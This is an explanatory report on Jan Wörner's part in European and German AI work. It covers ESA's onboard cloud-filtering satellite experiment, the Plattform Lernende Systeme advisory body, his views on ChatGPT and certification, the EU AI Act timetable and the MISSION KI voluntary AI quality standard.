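# Jan Wörner on German AI strategy: acatech and Plattform Lernende Systeme

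## Who is Jan Wörner, and what did the European Space Agency do with AI under him?

Johann-Dietrich (Jan) Wörner is a German civil engineer and science manager who led the European Space Agency (ESA) from July 2015 to February 2021. He then became one of the two presidents of acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering, which advises government and the public on technology. The presidency also made him co-chair, with the federal research minister, of the steering committee of Plattform Lernende Systeme, a government-founded network of about 200 AI experts. He has since left both posts, handing over to the IT security researcher Claudia Eckert on 1 July 2025, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme. He became scientific director of the Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies the same day, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *Jan Wörner new FIAS Director*.

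Wörner's own research is on buildings and building materials. His views on AI carried weight in Germany because he headed an academy with a public mandate to advise on technology policy and served alongside a minister on a body concerned only with AI.

### acatech and its two presidents

acatech began in 2002 as a council for the engineering sciences and took its present form in 2007. It has a mandate from the federal government and the Länder, the German states, to bring expert knowledge into policymaking, and acatech's *Mission* commits it to publishing all its results. It can recommend, but it makes no rules.

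acatech's members are scientists invited for their research, while its Senate consists of leading figures from technology companies and associations and from the large science organisations. According to acatech, the members decide the academy's goals and working methods, and the Senate advises on strategy and passes on proposals from industry. The academy likewise has two presidents, one from science and one from business. Wörner was the science president, first alongside Karl-Heinz Streibich and later alongside Thomas Weber. Eckert now holds that post, and Siegfried Russwurm, a former Siemens board member, became the business president in April 2026, according to acatech (2026). Members and outside experts work out the recommendations together in project groups, so an acatech position on AI is not necessarily Wörner's own.

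Most of acatech's funding is public. According to acatech's *Transparency*, the federal government, the 16 Länder jointly and Bavaria separately each pay a third of the basic grant, which was €3.75 million in 2021. Research in Germany's *Academies of sciences and humanities* gives a total budget of about €23.3 million for 2022, including €3.8 million in basic funding and €14.6 million in public project funding. BMFTR's *Gemeinsame institutionelle Forschungsförderung durch Bund und Länder 2025 (Soll)* lists a planned basic grant of €6.3 million for 2025.

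### From earthquake engineering to ESA

Wörner started out in earthquake engineering. During a stay in Japan, he researched the earthquake safety of nuclear power plants. His 1985 doctorate at Darmstadt was on how a building and the components inside it interact during an earthquake. He worked for an engineering consultancy in Frankfurt until 1990, became a professor at Darmstadt, and opened his own engineering office in 1994. His later research was on building materials, including glass, textiles and recycled concrete.

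From 1995 to 2007 Wörner was president of what is now TU Darmstadt, which became one of the first universities in Germany to win administrative autonomy. During those years he also began mediating public disputes over large technical projects. He led the regional dialogue forum on Frankfurt airport from 2000, and in February 2011 the government of Baden-Württemberg appointed him mediator for Stuttgart 21, a bitterly contested railway project. He headed the German Aerospace Center (DLR) from 2007 until he moved to ESA in 2015.

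Wörner left ESA at the end of February 2021, a little before his term ended. He told Clifford Holt of *The Innovation Platform* that his successor, Josef Aschbacher, was about to start and that he did not want staff to have two directors general at once. On 19 March, acatech's Executive Board elected Wörner president with immediate effect. In his statement on the election (acatech, 2021), he did not mention AI but called for a supportive policy framework, an unbroken chain from research to market, and a society that "uses and shapes new technologies in accordance with its own values".

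### AI at ESA and the Φ-lab

ESA dates its first activities on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to early 2015, some months before Wörner took office. AI became a higher priority for the agency during his term. ESA's Technology Strategy of 2018 placed AI "at the core of most current digital disruptions", and in the same year Bianca Hörsch became Chief Digital Officer. Her brief includes ESA's AI strategy, and she advises the Director General on digital transformation, according to DINAcon's *Bianca Hörsch*. Her role is the most direct formal link between Wörner's office and AI, but there is no known record of what he asked her to do.

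The best-known AI work came from the Φ-lab (phi-lab) at ESA's Earth observation centre in Frascati, near Rome, which tries new computing techniques on satellite data. ESA reported in 2019 that the lab focused mainly on AI, but also studied quantum computing and distributed ledgers and hosted researchers from companies such as Airbus. ESA's vacancy notice for the lab's first years, *Head of the Φ-lab* (2018), places the post under the head of the Future Systems Department, which belonged to the Directorate of Earth Observation Programmes. Aschbacher led that directorate from 2016 to 2021, so there were two layers of management between the lab's head and Wörner. Giuseppe Borghi has led the lab since June 2020, according to SatNews' *SmallSat Europe Speaker Focus* (2026).

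### Φ-sat-1, a satellite that sorts its own pictures

Φ-sat-1 is the clearest example of ESA's use of AI in these years because its engineers published both their method and their numerical results. It was an AI experiment aboard one of the two shoebox-sized satellites of the FSSCat mission, which a team at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia had proposed to monitor sea ice and soil moisture. A Vega rocket launched both satellites from French Guiana on 3 September 2020.

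The satellite's hyperspectral camera records each scene as a stack of images, one for each of many narrow wavelength bands, so every picture takes up a lot of data. A satellite this small has little power and a low-capacity radio link, the downlink, for sending data to the ground. Many of the pictures show mostly cloud and are useless for studying soil or vegetation. If the satellite can detect and discard those, it can use the downlink only for the useful ones.

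A neural network named CloudScout selected which images to send to the ground. *Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection* (2023) gives the rule as $y = f(x; \theta)$, where $x$ is the image, $\theta$ is the network's learned weights and $y$ is the output. The satellite discards the image as too cloudy if $y = 1$ and sends it to the ground if $y = 0$. The threshold was 70% cloud cover, as Giuffrida, Diana and colleagues explain in *CloudScout* (2020).

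The camera was new, so the developers had no pictures from it to train the network on. Instead they took 21,546 image stacks from Sentinel-2, an older European satellite, converted them to resemble the new camera's output, and doubled the set by adding noisy copies. Most of these images were either wholly overcast or wholly clear, which made a 70% cloud threshold hard to learn, so the developers trained the network in two steps. They first trained it to separate images above and below 30% cloud, which taught it what clouds look like. They then froze the layers that recognise shapes and retrained only the decision layers at 70%.

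The two possible mistakes do not cost the same. A cloudy image that slips through wastes some bandwidth, whereas a clear image that the network takes for a cloudy one is gone for good. The mission therefore demanded at least 85% accuracy but allowed wrongly discarded images to make up no more than 1.2% of the total. To get there, Giuffrida and colleagues changed the loss function, the score that training tries to minimise:

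$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left[\,y_i \log \hat{y}_i + 2\,(1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{y}_i)\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label (1 for cloudy), $\hat{y}_i$ is the network's estimated probability of cloud, and $N$ is the number of images. The factor 2 doubles the penalty for calling a clear image cloudy.

The network reached 92% accuracy. Out of every 100 images, it correctly discarded about 32 cloudy ones and wrongly discarded 1; it correctly kept about 60 and wrongly kept about 7 cloudy ones. With that share of cloudy images, the satellite would send about a third fewer images. Each decision took 325 milliseconds at 1.8 watts on the Myriad 2, a commercial Intel vision chip. The network took up 2.1 megabytes, small enough for operators to upload an improved version by radio.

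These results come from tests on the ground, using converted Sentinel-2 images. They may also overstate the network's accuracy. Giuffrida and colleagues call the 92% a test-set figure in their abstract, but in their results section they count all 43,092 images, including those used for training. On 24 scenes chosen to be difficult, with salt lakes or snow next to cloud, the network got 16 right. It mistook ice on the Aral Sea for cloud, and it classified a foggy scene at Bonneville as almost certainly clear because its training images included no fog.

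In orbit, the satellite at first saved every image together with the network's classification so that people could compare the two, according to eeNews Europe's *First satellite with AI on board uses Intel chip*. ESA's *Cloud mask from ɸ-sat-1* (2020) then called the filtering a success that was "significantly reducing aggregated downlink costs", but gave no figure for the saving or for accuracy in flight. Mission engineers Giuffrida, Fanucci and Meoni (2021), in *The Φ-Sat-1 mission*, describe the network as the first deep neural network of its type to run on a dedicated chip aboard a satellite. It seems well established that the system worked in space, but how much it saved is much less clear.

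The Dutch company cosine built the camera and led the project, with the University of Pisa and the firms Sinergise and Ubotica as partners and funding from ESA. Aschbacher announced the first results, Via Satellite (2020) reported. The CloudScout developers thank three ESA employees by name. Wörner is not among them, which is unsurprising for the head of an agency of that size. ESA launched a successor, Φsat-2, in August 2024, more than three years after Wörner left. ESA's *Introducing Φsat-2* lists ship detection, image compression and wildfire detection among the satellite's AI applications.

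### Collision avoidance

ESA also tried using AI to help prevent satellite collisions. ESA's *Artificial intelligence behind 21st Century spaceflight* (2021) reports that by 2020 the agency was making about 20 avoidance manoeuvres a year, and that in January 2021 it counted 28,210 pieces of debris large enough to damage or destroy a working satellite. When tracking predicts a close approach, the satellite's operator receives a series of automatic warnings, each with an updated estimate of the risk. The operator has until about a day before the encounter to decide whether to move the satellite, which uses scarce resources.

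A model that predicts the final risk from early warnings would help with that decision. Hardly anyone could build one, because the warnings contain sensitive details about private and government satellites, and the satellites' owners do not publish them. In October 2019 ESA released an anonymised set of its own warnings from 2015 to 2019 and invited outsiders to compete at predicting the final risk of each encounter. *Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge* (Uriot, Abay et al., 2020) reports on the contest, which came from ESA's Advanced Concepts Team and its Space Debris Office. *Towards Automated Satellite Conjunction Management with Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) covers a neural network trained on the same data, described there as the only public set of its kind. This research was meant to support human operators, and satellites that decide on their own to avoid a collision are much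 further off.

Wörner's part in the AI work is again not on record, but he did push for debris removal. He told Holt that it had been "very difficult to convince our Member States" to pay for it, and that he was delighted to have succeeded.

### What Wörner himself said about AI at ESA

Wörner's slogan at the agency was "Space 4.0". ESA's *Jan Woerner during an interaction with media on Space 4.0* (2017) defines it as an era in which space, once reserved for a few governments, opens up to companies, universities and citizens. AI has only a minor place in the idea. When he spoke at Φ-week in 2018, an ESA conference on the kind of technology the Φ-lab works with, one of his slides listed AI last, after digitalisation, the internet of things, blockchain and cyber security (Wörner, 2018, *#Space 4.0*).

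Wörner made his one substantial statement on AI from these years on 27 January 2021, a month before he left ESA. ESA and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) were opening a joint laboratory in Kaiserslautern to work on satellite data analysis and collision avoidance, among other things. In DFKI's *AI for Spaceflight* (2021), he said AI would open up "completely new possibilities for the entire spectrum of spaceflight". He wanted it to extract knowledge from satellite and probe data, make satellites more autonomous and reliable, and improve how people and machines work together. He also saw a use for it in ESA's own administration, for "knowledge management". He did not mention risks or rules.

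The laboratory is also the initiative where Wörner's own contribution is easiest to trace. It belonged to ESA_Lab@, a scheme under which ESA sets up joint labs with universities and research institutes. Wörner had been promoting the scheme since at least 2017, when he presented it as a hub for "disruptive innovation" in *EURO(PE) and SPACE* (Wörner, 2017). The scheme also produced labs with a focus on AI at Oxford and University College London. However, it was open to any field, so his support for it is weak evidence of a particular interest in AI.

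AI did not come up in Wörner's farewell interview with Holt, even when they discussed computing. On that subject, he talked about digital twins, which are simulations of a spacecraft or the whole Earth used to try out events before they happen, and about paying industry contracts in one week instead of three or four.

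## What is Plattform Lernende Systeme, and what did Wörner do as co-chair?

Plattform Lernende Systeme ("learning systems platform") advises on AI but cannot make rules or award research money. Wörner co-chaired its steering committee from early 2023 until 1 July 2025, a much shorter period than his acatech presidency. The public record of those years consists mostly of papers, events and short statements, and includes almost nothing about what the committee decided.

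### From working group to minister

The federal research ministry founded Plattform Lernende Systeme in 2017 at the suggestion of acatech and the Hightech-Forum, a panel that advised the government on innovation policy. According to the platform's progress report for 2022, *Mit KI zu Innovation und nachhaltigem Wachstum*, its members come from research, business and civil society and work unpaid. They work in seven groups. Four deal with questions that affect every use of AI: technical foundations, work and training, security together with law and ethics, and business models. The other three cover transport, health care and robots that learn.

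The groups write discussion papers, guides and recommendations. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *KI verantwortlich gestalten* (2025), an office at acatech, with staff in Munich and Berlin, coordinates the drafting, publishes the results and adapts them for policymakers, specialists and the general public. The research ministry appoints all members of the steering committee, which sets the overall direction.

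The committee sometimes writes papers itself. At its seventh meeting, a web conference in May 2020, it discussed how AI could help in the pandemic, according to acatech's *Strengthening the resilience of our economy and society* (2020). The co-chairs were Anja Karliczek, then research minister, and Karl-Heinz Streibich, then acatech's business president. The members agreed to write a position paper, which came out that November. In it they called for AI systems that independent bodies can certify, for European data spaces and for better AI skills, but warned against overregulation, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Zukunftsfähig mit KI* (2020).

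More often the work starts in a working group, and the office then spreads the results as widely as it can. In 2024, a year with many elections, the platform published a white paper on generative AI and democracy. Its recommendations included labelling AI-generated content and teaching people to judge what they see online. The platform also built a website on the subject, and its members spoke at the digital conference re:publica, at a public evening in Munich and at an event for young journalists, according to acatech's *Digital transformation*. In the white paper, the experts said that nobody had yet proved that deepfakes changed the outcome of an election, but argued that the mere attempt undermines trust in democratic institutions, Plattform Lernende Systeme reported.

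### How much influence does it have?

The platform's main asset is its access to the research minister, who co-chairs the steering committee and hears the working groups' results in person. But the minister can ignore those results, and decisions on laws and budgets are made elsewhere. For example, the ministry presented its 2023 AI action plan to the Bundestag's research committee, whose agenda for 29 November is in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 61. Sitzung* (2023).

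The platform seems only partly to be the "independent broker" it calls itself, because the ministry founded it, supplies one co-chair and selects the whole steering committee. Companies also had far more seats than any other group on that committee, which sets the agenda. Of its 14 members in 2025, eight worked for companies, including SAP, Bosch, Infineon and the translation firm DeepL, and three for universities or research organisations. The other three were the minister, acatech's president and Frank Riemensperger, whom the platform listed without an affiliation. No member represented a trade union or a consumer group, although civil society does have members in the working groups. This does not show that companies dictated the results.

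Independent assessments of the platform's influence, favourable or critical, are hard to find. Most of the praise comes from people who were running it. Bettina Stark-Watzinger, research minister from 2021 to 2024, wrote as co-chair in the 2022 progress report that it had become the central place for dialogue on AI. Dorothee Bär, the current minister, also writing as co-chair, credits it with bringing the key people together. DFKI, the AI research centre, describes the platform's structure but does not assess its effect, and in any case DFKI's Wolfgang Wahlster sits on the steering committee.

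The platform's influence would be hard to measure even with a proper evaluation, because the government gets similar advice from many sources and acatech has other ways of reaching it. For example, acatech organised the Future Council of Olaf Scholz, then chancellor, which met him on 26 January 2024 to discuss generative AI, according to acatech's *Future Council of the Federal Chancellor* (2024). So if a recommendation from the platform later appears in government policy, that is weak evidence that the platform caused it.

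### The AI strategy and the figures for 2022

The platform is a year older than Germany's national AI strategy, which the federal government adopted in November 2018. The government promised about €3 billion for AI up to 2025 and at least 100 new professorships. In a December 2020 update, it raised the funding to €5 billion. The platform's task within this policy is to bring experts together, explain the technology and point out where research fails to reach companies. It also tracks how Germany is doing in AI with twelve indicators, based partly on its own research and partly on figures from other institutions.

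The 2022 edition gives a good idea of the situation shortly before Wörner became co-chair:

| Indicator | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Additional federal AI funding since 2019 | €2.9 billion | September 2022 |
| New AI professorships since 2019 | 100, of which 33 went to people recruited from abroad | May 2022 |
| Scientific articles on AI | 6,732 | 2021 |
| Private investment in AI | $1.98 billion | 2021 |
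| New AI patents by researchers in Germany | 766 | 2019 |
| Publicly funded centres helping firms adopt AI | 103 | 2022 |
| Employees with AI skills or AI-related work | 3.6% | 2021 |

Germany ranked sixth in the world for AI publications. Public money had paid for professorships, research groups and advice centres, and the government had met its target for professorships. The weak points were mostly in business. Plattform Lernende Systeme noted that Germany registered comparatively few AI patents, fewer people were founding AI start-ups, many companies hesitated to use AI, and the country was behind in AI hardware.

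The report counted Germany among the leaders in several areas of AI, including language technology, ahead of the United States and China. This was one of its more confident judgements, and it held up poorly. The platform presented the report on 13 December 2022, according to acatech's *With AI to sustainable growth* (2022), two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a later white paper, Plattform Lernende Systeme acknowledged that the most advanced generative models came from the United States and China.

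The most recent comparison does not include matching figures, but it shows the same weakness. The steering committee heard in June 2026 that Germany still lagged behind its competitors in private AI investment and new AI companies, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme (2026). Small and medium-sized firms account for almost half of Germany's economic output, but relatively few of them used AI on a large scale. The government's headline target is now a share of economic output, whereas the 2018 strategy promised funding and professorships.

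### When Wörner became co-chair

Wörner became co-chair of the platform almost two years after his election as acatech president. Only one of the academy's two presidents holds the post at a time. Streibich held it in 2020. Reinhard Ploss, a former chief executive of the chipmaker Infineon, was co-chair by 9 December 2022, when he was due to appear with Stark-Watzinger at the government's Digital Summit, according to acatech's *Digital Summit* (2022). Ploss also chaired the January 2023 meeting with her.

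Wörner probably became co-chair in February 2023 and held the post for a little under two and a half years. The 2022 progress report can suggest that he started earlier, because the version now online lists him as co-chair and opens with forewords by Stark-Watzinger and by him, his partly about sovereignty. But that version also has the note "until January 2023: Reinhard Ploss", so the platform must have revised the report after its launch. Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025) mentions a "four-year term" in its notice of Wörner's departure, which fits his acatech presidency and not his time as co-chair.

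The change also moved the post from acatech's business presidents, Streibich and Ploss, to its science presidents, with whom it has stayed.

### The steering committee under Wörner

The steering committee held its eleventh meeting, the last before Wörner became co-chair, at the end of January 2023. ChatGPT, released two months earlier, was first on the agenda. acatech's *Steering Committee of Plattform Lernende Systeme* (2023) describes the discussion. Volker Tresp, a machine-learning professor in Munich, explained what large language models could do and suggested uses in customer service and technical support. Participants then said Germany needed its own language model. Elsa Kirchner, who leads the robotics group, presented hybrid AI, which combines learning from data with rules and knowledge supplied by people and can need fewer resources. Jörn Müller-Quade, a cryptographer in Karlsruhe,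 argued that companies needed more legal certainty about using data for AI.

The next meeting with a published account is the sixteenth, held after Wörner had left. He probably chaired most or all of meetings twelve to fifteen together with the minister. The committee met about every eight months from May 2020 to January 2023, and at that rate it would have met three or four times in his term. The agendas and outcomes of meetings twelve to fifteen are not publicly known, so it is impossible to say what Wörner put on the agenda or which decisions he influenced. The platform's English news list covers spring 2023 to spring 2025 in some detail, with white papers, interviews and web services, but has no report of a steering committee meeting.

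The platform's publications from these years give some indirect evidence. Several took up subjects from the January 2023 meeting:

- A white paper on European language models set out the most urgent research needs. Another recommended an open German-language data set that companies could use commercially.
- A short publication explained hybrid AI and where it might be safer or easier to understand than models trained only on data.
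- A white paper on data protection asked lawmakers to recognise technical methods of protecting privacy, so that companies using them would know they were acting legally.

The groups were already building expertise on these subjects before the meeting, and Tresp, Kirchner and Müller-Quade each led a group. The committee could have set the groups' topics, but the groups may well have shaped the committee's agenda more than it shaped theirs. Other papers from Wörner's time, on courts, drug development, hospital administration and AI that runs directly on phones or machines, have no visible link to any steering committee meeting.

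Wörner's own role is most visible at public events. He spoke in favour of certifying AI applications at the platform's conference in June 2023, which drew more than 200 guests, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Leading the way*. On 19 March 2024 he took part as co-chair in an evening event in Munich on AI and personal data, which acatech describes in *Personal data* (2024). The discussion was about how companies could use such data for better health care or safer roads without taking away people's control over it.

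He also spoke for the platform in acatech's annual reports. The foreword to the *Jahresbericht 2023*, which he signed with Thomas Weber and Manfred Rauhmeier, mentions the platform's work on AI applications and the AI Act, but most emphasizes giving the public an active part in shaping AI. In the report for 2024 he said that AI "must be developed in accordance with democratic and ethical principles" so that everyone can take part and have equal opportunities. These are general aims that hardly anyone involved in German AI policy would have objected to. They suit a co-chair who represents some 200 experts with differing views, but it is hard to tell from them what he would have done differently from Ploss or Eckert.

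### The handover and the High-Tech Agenda

When Eckert succeeded Wörner, she had been a member of the platform's working group on IT security, law and ethics since 2017. She heads the Fraunhofer Institute for Applied and Integrated Security and is a professor at the Technical University of Munich. Bär had become research minister in May. Plattform Lernende Systeme names Stark-Watzinger as Bär's predecessor as co-chair, although Cem Özdemir had run the ministry from November 2024. It is unclear whether he ever acted as co-chair alongside Wörner.

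In her foreword to the 2025 progress report, Eckert argued that Germany should invest mainly in domain-specific AI, meaning systems built for a particular field such as manufacturing or medicine. Bär's foreword was about the High-Tech Agenda, the new government's programme for six key technologies, including AI. The agenda's main AI target is to generate ten per cent of Germany's economic output with AI by 2030.

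That target was a subject of the sixteenth meeting, the first with a published account under the new leadership. Plattform Lernende Systeme reported that Bär discussed the agenda with the committee and that members asked for clear, measurable indicators and for coordination across ministries. Their request for indicators seems justified, because the government could reach or miss the same target depending on how it counts. In the German text, Bär wants a tenth of output to be "KI-basiert" (AI-based), while the platform's English accounts describe it once as output generated "using AI" and once as "by AI". If a car factory plans its shifts with AI, its output might count in full under a loose definition and hardly at all under a strict one.

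At the same meeting, Björn Heismann of Siemens Healthineers said that the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules overlap but do not fit together properly, and that this is hardest on smaller firms. Participants agreed that Europe needed a new balance between regulation and innovation.

By the seventeenth meeting, on 22 June 2026, the government had an AI roadmap with 25 milestones and 27 packages of measures. Plattform Lernende Systeme lists an AI gigafactory (a very large computing centre for AI) and internationally successful domain-specific systems among its key projects. Eckert, who chaired the meeting, praised the roadmap's detail but warned that the government had to consider early how the measures depend on one another. Other speakers wanted funding that could keep up with AI development. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi of TU Darmstadt warned that AI agents could automate cyberattacks on a new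 scale, and participants asked for these risks to be taken more seriously in research and public communication. The platform's next task is to analyse what makes AI succeed in Germany's key industries.

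## What did Wörner say about ChatGPT, and how did he want AI regulated?

Wörner found ChatGPT useful for first ideas but too unreliable for research. He wanted lawmakers to leave room for experiment, and he wanted independent bodies to check and certify AI applications. He said this in a handful of short statements between 2022 and 2024. Most come from event reports by acatech and the platform, which paraphrase him more than they quote him.

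### The statements, 2022 to 2024

The earliest statement is his foreword to the 2022 progress report of Plattform Lernende Systeme, which does not mention ChatGPT or generative AI. He argued that for many new technologies it is in principle impossible to state all the boundary conditions in advance. He therefore wanted regulation to avoid unnecessary barriers and leave room for innovation, so that people can learn together where AI is valuable and where it needs limits. He added that the highest aim is for digital technology to serve people and respect their values.

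The weak point of this argument is that some people are harmed while everyone else is learning. If a hiring program discriminates, for example, the rejected applicants lose a chance at the job and may never find out why.

On 14 March 2023 Wörner opened a public evening on ChatGPT in Munich by describing his own experiments with it, according to acatech's *Generative AI and ChatGPT* (2023). ChatGPT had written a convincing description of acatech and a poem about it, but gave a wrong answer when he asked who the academy's president was. He concluded that it was helpful for "rough" ideas and amusing texts, but that anyone doing serious research should rely on verified sources for now.

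Wörner's question was hard for the ChatGPT of early 2023. acatech has two presidents, Wörner had been in office only since March 2021, and the model's knowledge ended in 2021, as Volker Tresp told the audience. A language model also produces the most likely continuation of a text, whether or not it is true, so it can invent a name as easily as it can repeat an outdated one. acatech did not record whether the answer was invented or outdated. The difference affects how well his advice has aged, because chatbots can now search the web, which helps a great deal with outdated answers, but they still sometimes make things up.

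Wörner judged ChatGPT only as it was at the time, while other speakers that evening made bold forecasts. Tresp expected it to be a game-changer, and Johannes Hoffart of the software company SAP thought people would soon write hardly any original program code.

On 14 June 2023, the day the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act, Wörner spoke about regulation at Plattform Lernende Systeme's conference in Berlin. He proposed certification to control the potential risks of AI applications, the platform reported. Applications that passed could carry a seal to assure their quality and create trust. He did not specify whether certification should be compulsory or which applications would need it. He also called for the public to actively help shape AI, and warned against forgoing "the potential of AI out of sheer fear".

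Plattform Lernende Systeme had been calling for certification since 2020, before Wörner proposed it. According to the platform, its experts also wrote a white paper on when to certify AI systems, by which criteria and with what infrastructure.

In January 2024 Wörner took part in a two-day conference in Tutzing, Bavaria, with about 30 participants. acatech's *The Ketchup has finally slid out onto the plate* (2024) reports that he asked for a calmer debate, because AI "will not create a new reality either". He wanted people to discuss realistic scenarios and not slow down useful innovation too much in advance. In the panel discussion, Gitta Kutyniok, a mathematician in Munich, raised the danger of AI-based discrimination. Wörner argued that the risks certainly existed but that people could manage them, for example by having an independent body check and certify applications.

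Wörner's last known statement on the subject is an appeal to democratic and ethical principles in acatech's annual report for 2024. It is the hardest of his statements to turn into a rule, because a tester can't easily measure whether software is "democratic".

### The AI Act and its timetable

The AI Act became law in 2024. It has four levels of risk, which depend on what people use a system for, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*:

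- **Unacceptable risk:** The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour in unrelated areas of life) and emotion recognition at work.
- **High risk:** Companies may sell these systems only if they meet strict duties. Examples are software that scores exams, decides on credit or sorts CVs.
- **Limited risk:** Transparency duties apply. A chatbot's users, for instance, must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine.
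- **Minimal risk:** The Act imposes no duties. Most AI systems are at this level.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have their own rules because they have no single use. Their providers must document how they trained and tested the model and show that they respect copyright. Models trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations are subject to stricter duties, as Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI Act der Europäischen Union* explains. Some critics regard computing power alone as a poor measure of a model's risk.

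The EU amended the Act in mid-2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The current timetable comes from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, without fines for their providers at first |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement begins |
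| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; transparency rules for certain content generators already on the market before August |
| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI under supervision |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The high-risk duties would otherwise have begun to apply in August 2026. They were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards can presume that it meets the corresponding duties. Without them, it must work out for itself what the law requires. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen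 Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the amendment was largely cosmetic and only bought time, because the demands on high-risk systems are still excessive.

This history partly supports Wörner's view that nobody can set all the conditions in advance. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the Parliament and the member states added one during the negotiations. Lawmakers added the ninth ban, which covers AI "nudification" apps and child sexual abuse material, only in the 2026 amendment. But his argument does not hold for every rule, because lawmakers could ban social scoring without first letting companies experiment with it.

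Germany was also late. It missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for member states to name their supervisory authorities because its governing coalition had collapsed in late 2024, according to the Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*. The Bundestag passed the implementing law in June 2026, ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported. The Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms and energy networks, became the central AI supervisor in late July, according to Bundesnetzagentur (2026).

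Wörner was co-chair of the platform during the final negotiations on the Act, its adoption and the start of the first bans, but no direct verdict by him on it was found. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI Act*, an interview from 2025, two other members, the law professor Ruth Janal and Corina Apachiţe of the car supplier AUMOVIO, gave their own views on whether it helps or hinders European companies. Wörner's own statements point in both directions. The foreword suggests unease about detailed rules made in advance, but his support for certification fits well with a law that requires checks before a product goes on sale.

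### MISSION KI's testing standard

When Wörner recommended independent checks at Tutzing, his own academy, acatech, was receiving federal money to develop the tests. It ran the MISSION KI initiative from May 2023 to December 2025 with €32 million in federal funding. The initiative also linked data spaces, opened AI centres in Berlin and Kaiserslautern and supported start-ups, so testing cost only part of that sum. According to acatech's *MISSION KI* (2023), the stated aim at the public launch in November 2023 was a voluntary German quality label for AI, and Wörner's statement for the initiative was about strategic sovereignty.

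acatech therefore had an interest in the remedy its president was promoting. That is a reason to look closely at his claim, but probably not an explanation for it, because the idea was older than his presidency.

In Berlin in November 2025, the partners presented a voluntary quality standard and a digital portal that guides companies through the test. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) describes both. VDE, a German electrical engineering association that also tests products, developed the standard with the consultancy PwC, the Fraunhofer institute IAIS and two AI testing organisations. In its announcement, VDE promises companies a test report but does not mention a label.

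The standard covers only systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold. It has six quality dimensions: data, non-discrimination, transparency, human oversight, reliability and cybersecurity. According to the OECD's *MISSION KI*, an assessment goes as follows:

1. The company describes the system, its purpose and the setting in which people will use it.
2. It decides how much protection the use requires in each dimension: high, moderate or low. Non-discrimination hardly matters for software that distributes electricity, for instance, but reliability always counts.
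3. It grades the system from A to D on a catalogue of specific, observable points and collects evidence for each grade.
4. It compares the grades with the protection needs. A high need requires an A, and the system passes only if it reaches the required grade on every criterion.

Companies can do all this themselves, and outside validation is optional. A pass means the documented measures look appropriate, but the standard does not quantify the risk that remains. A small company can show investors or public buyers the result, which is more solid than its own advertising. VDE also expects the process to prepare companies for the AI Act.

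It is unclear how many companies have completed an assessment, and the OECD's catalogue lists no use cases for the standard yet. By February 2026 VDE was offering companies help with their evaluations, according to its *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Some of the organisations that wrote the standard can therefore earn money from its use. That is normal in product testing, but it gives them a reason to make the standard popular as well as strict.

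### A hiring tool under the Act and under a seal

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants. This is a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the company will have several duties under the Act. It must look for foreseeable harms, such as a ranking that penalises career breaks, and keep doing so for as long as the software is on the market. Its training data must be representative and largely free of errors. If the software was trained on past hiring decisions that favoured men, the company has to deal with that bias. It must write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and give recruiters clear instructions. A human must be able to supervise the software and stop it at any time.

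The company then assesses whether it has met these duties, registers the software in an EU database, declares that it conforms and attaches the CE mark. It has to repeat these steps after a fundamental change to the software. The company does the assessment itself because the Act requires an outside testing body mainly for biometric systems. According to the platform's explainer, outside testing isn't required more widely because the bodies that might do it still lack expertise and standards.

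The MISSION KI standard is not open to this software because it is above the high-risk threshold. The company could still use the method as a rehearsal. The need for protection against discrimination would surely be high, so the software would need an A there. If the company had compared the rankings of men and women but never checked for age, the software might get a B and fail. The exercise would give the company a graded result now, showing where the software is weak. But it would give applicants no legal rights, and the company could still sell the software if it failed.

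The standard is more useful for a system such as a chatbot that answers applicants' questions about holidays and working hours but has no part in selecting applicants. For such a system, the Act requires little more than telling people they are talking to a machine. The voluntary test would also cover whether the answers are reliable and whether the company protects applicants' data.

Wörner asked for a check by an independent body, but under both procedures the company can assess its own product. A seal like the one he described would fill that gap for the CV software, although somebody would have to pay for it and there would have to be enough qualified testers. The digital industry association Bitkom already worries about testing capacity for products that do need an outside assessment. In Bitkom's *AI Act comes to Germany*, its president warns that testing bodies "must not become a bottleneck",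 as happened under the EU's rules for medical devices.

Voluntary seals can also lose their meaning. *Whitepaper Zertifizierung* (2023) cites a study of large German shopping sites, which found that only 14 per cent of the products labelled as sustainable had a credible seal that a third party had checked. If every AI company can design its own seal, buyers will learn little from the seals.

### General-purpose models and agents

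A certificate states that one version of a system met a standard for one purpose. This suits CV software quite well and medical devices even better. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which people may use both to write poems and to assess job applicants, because a tester cannot work out how much protection a use requires before knowing what the use will be.

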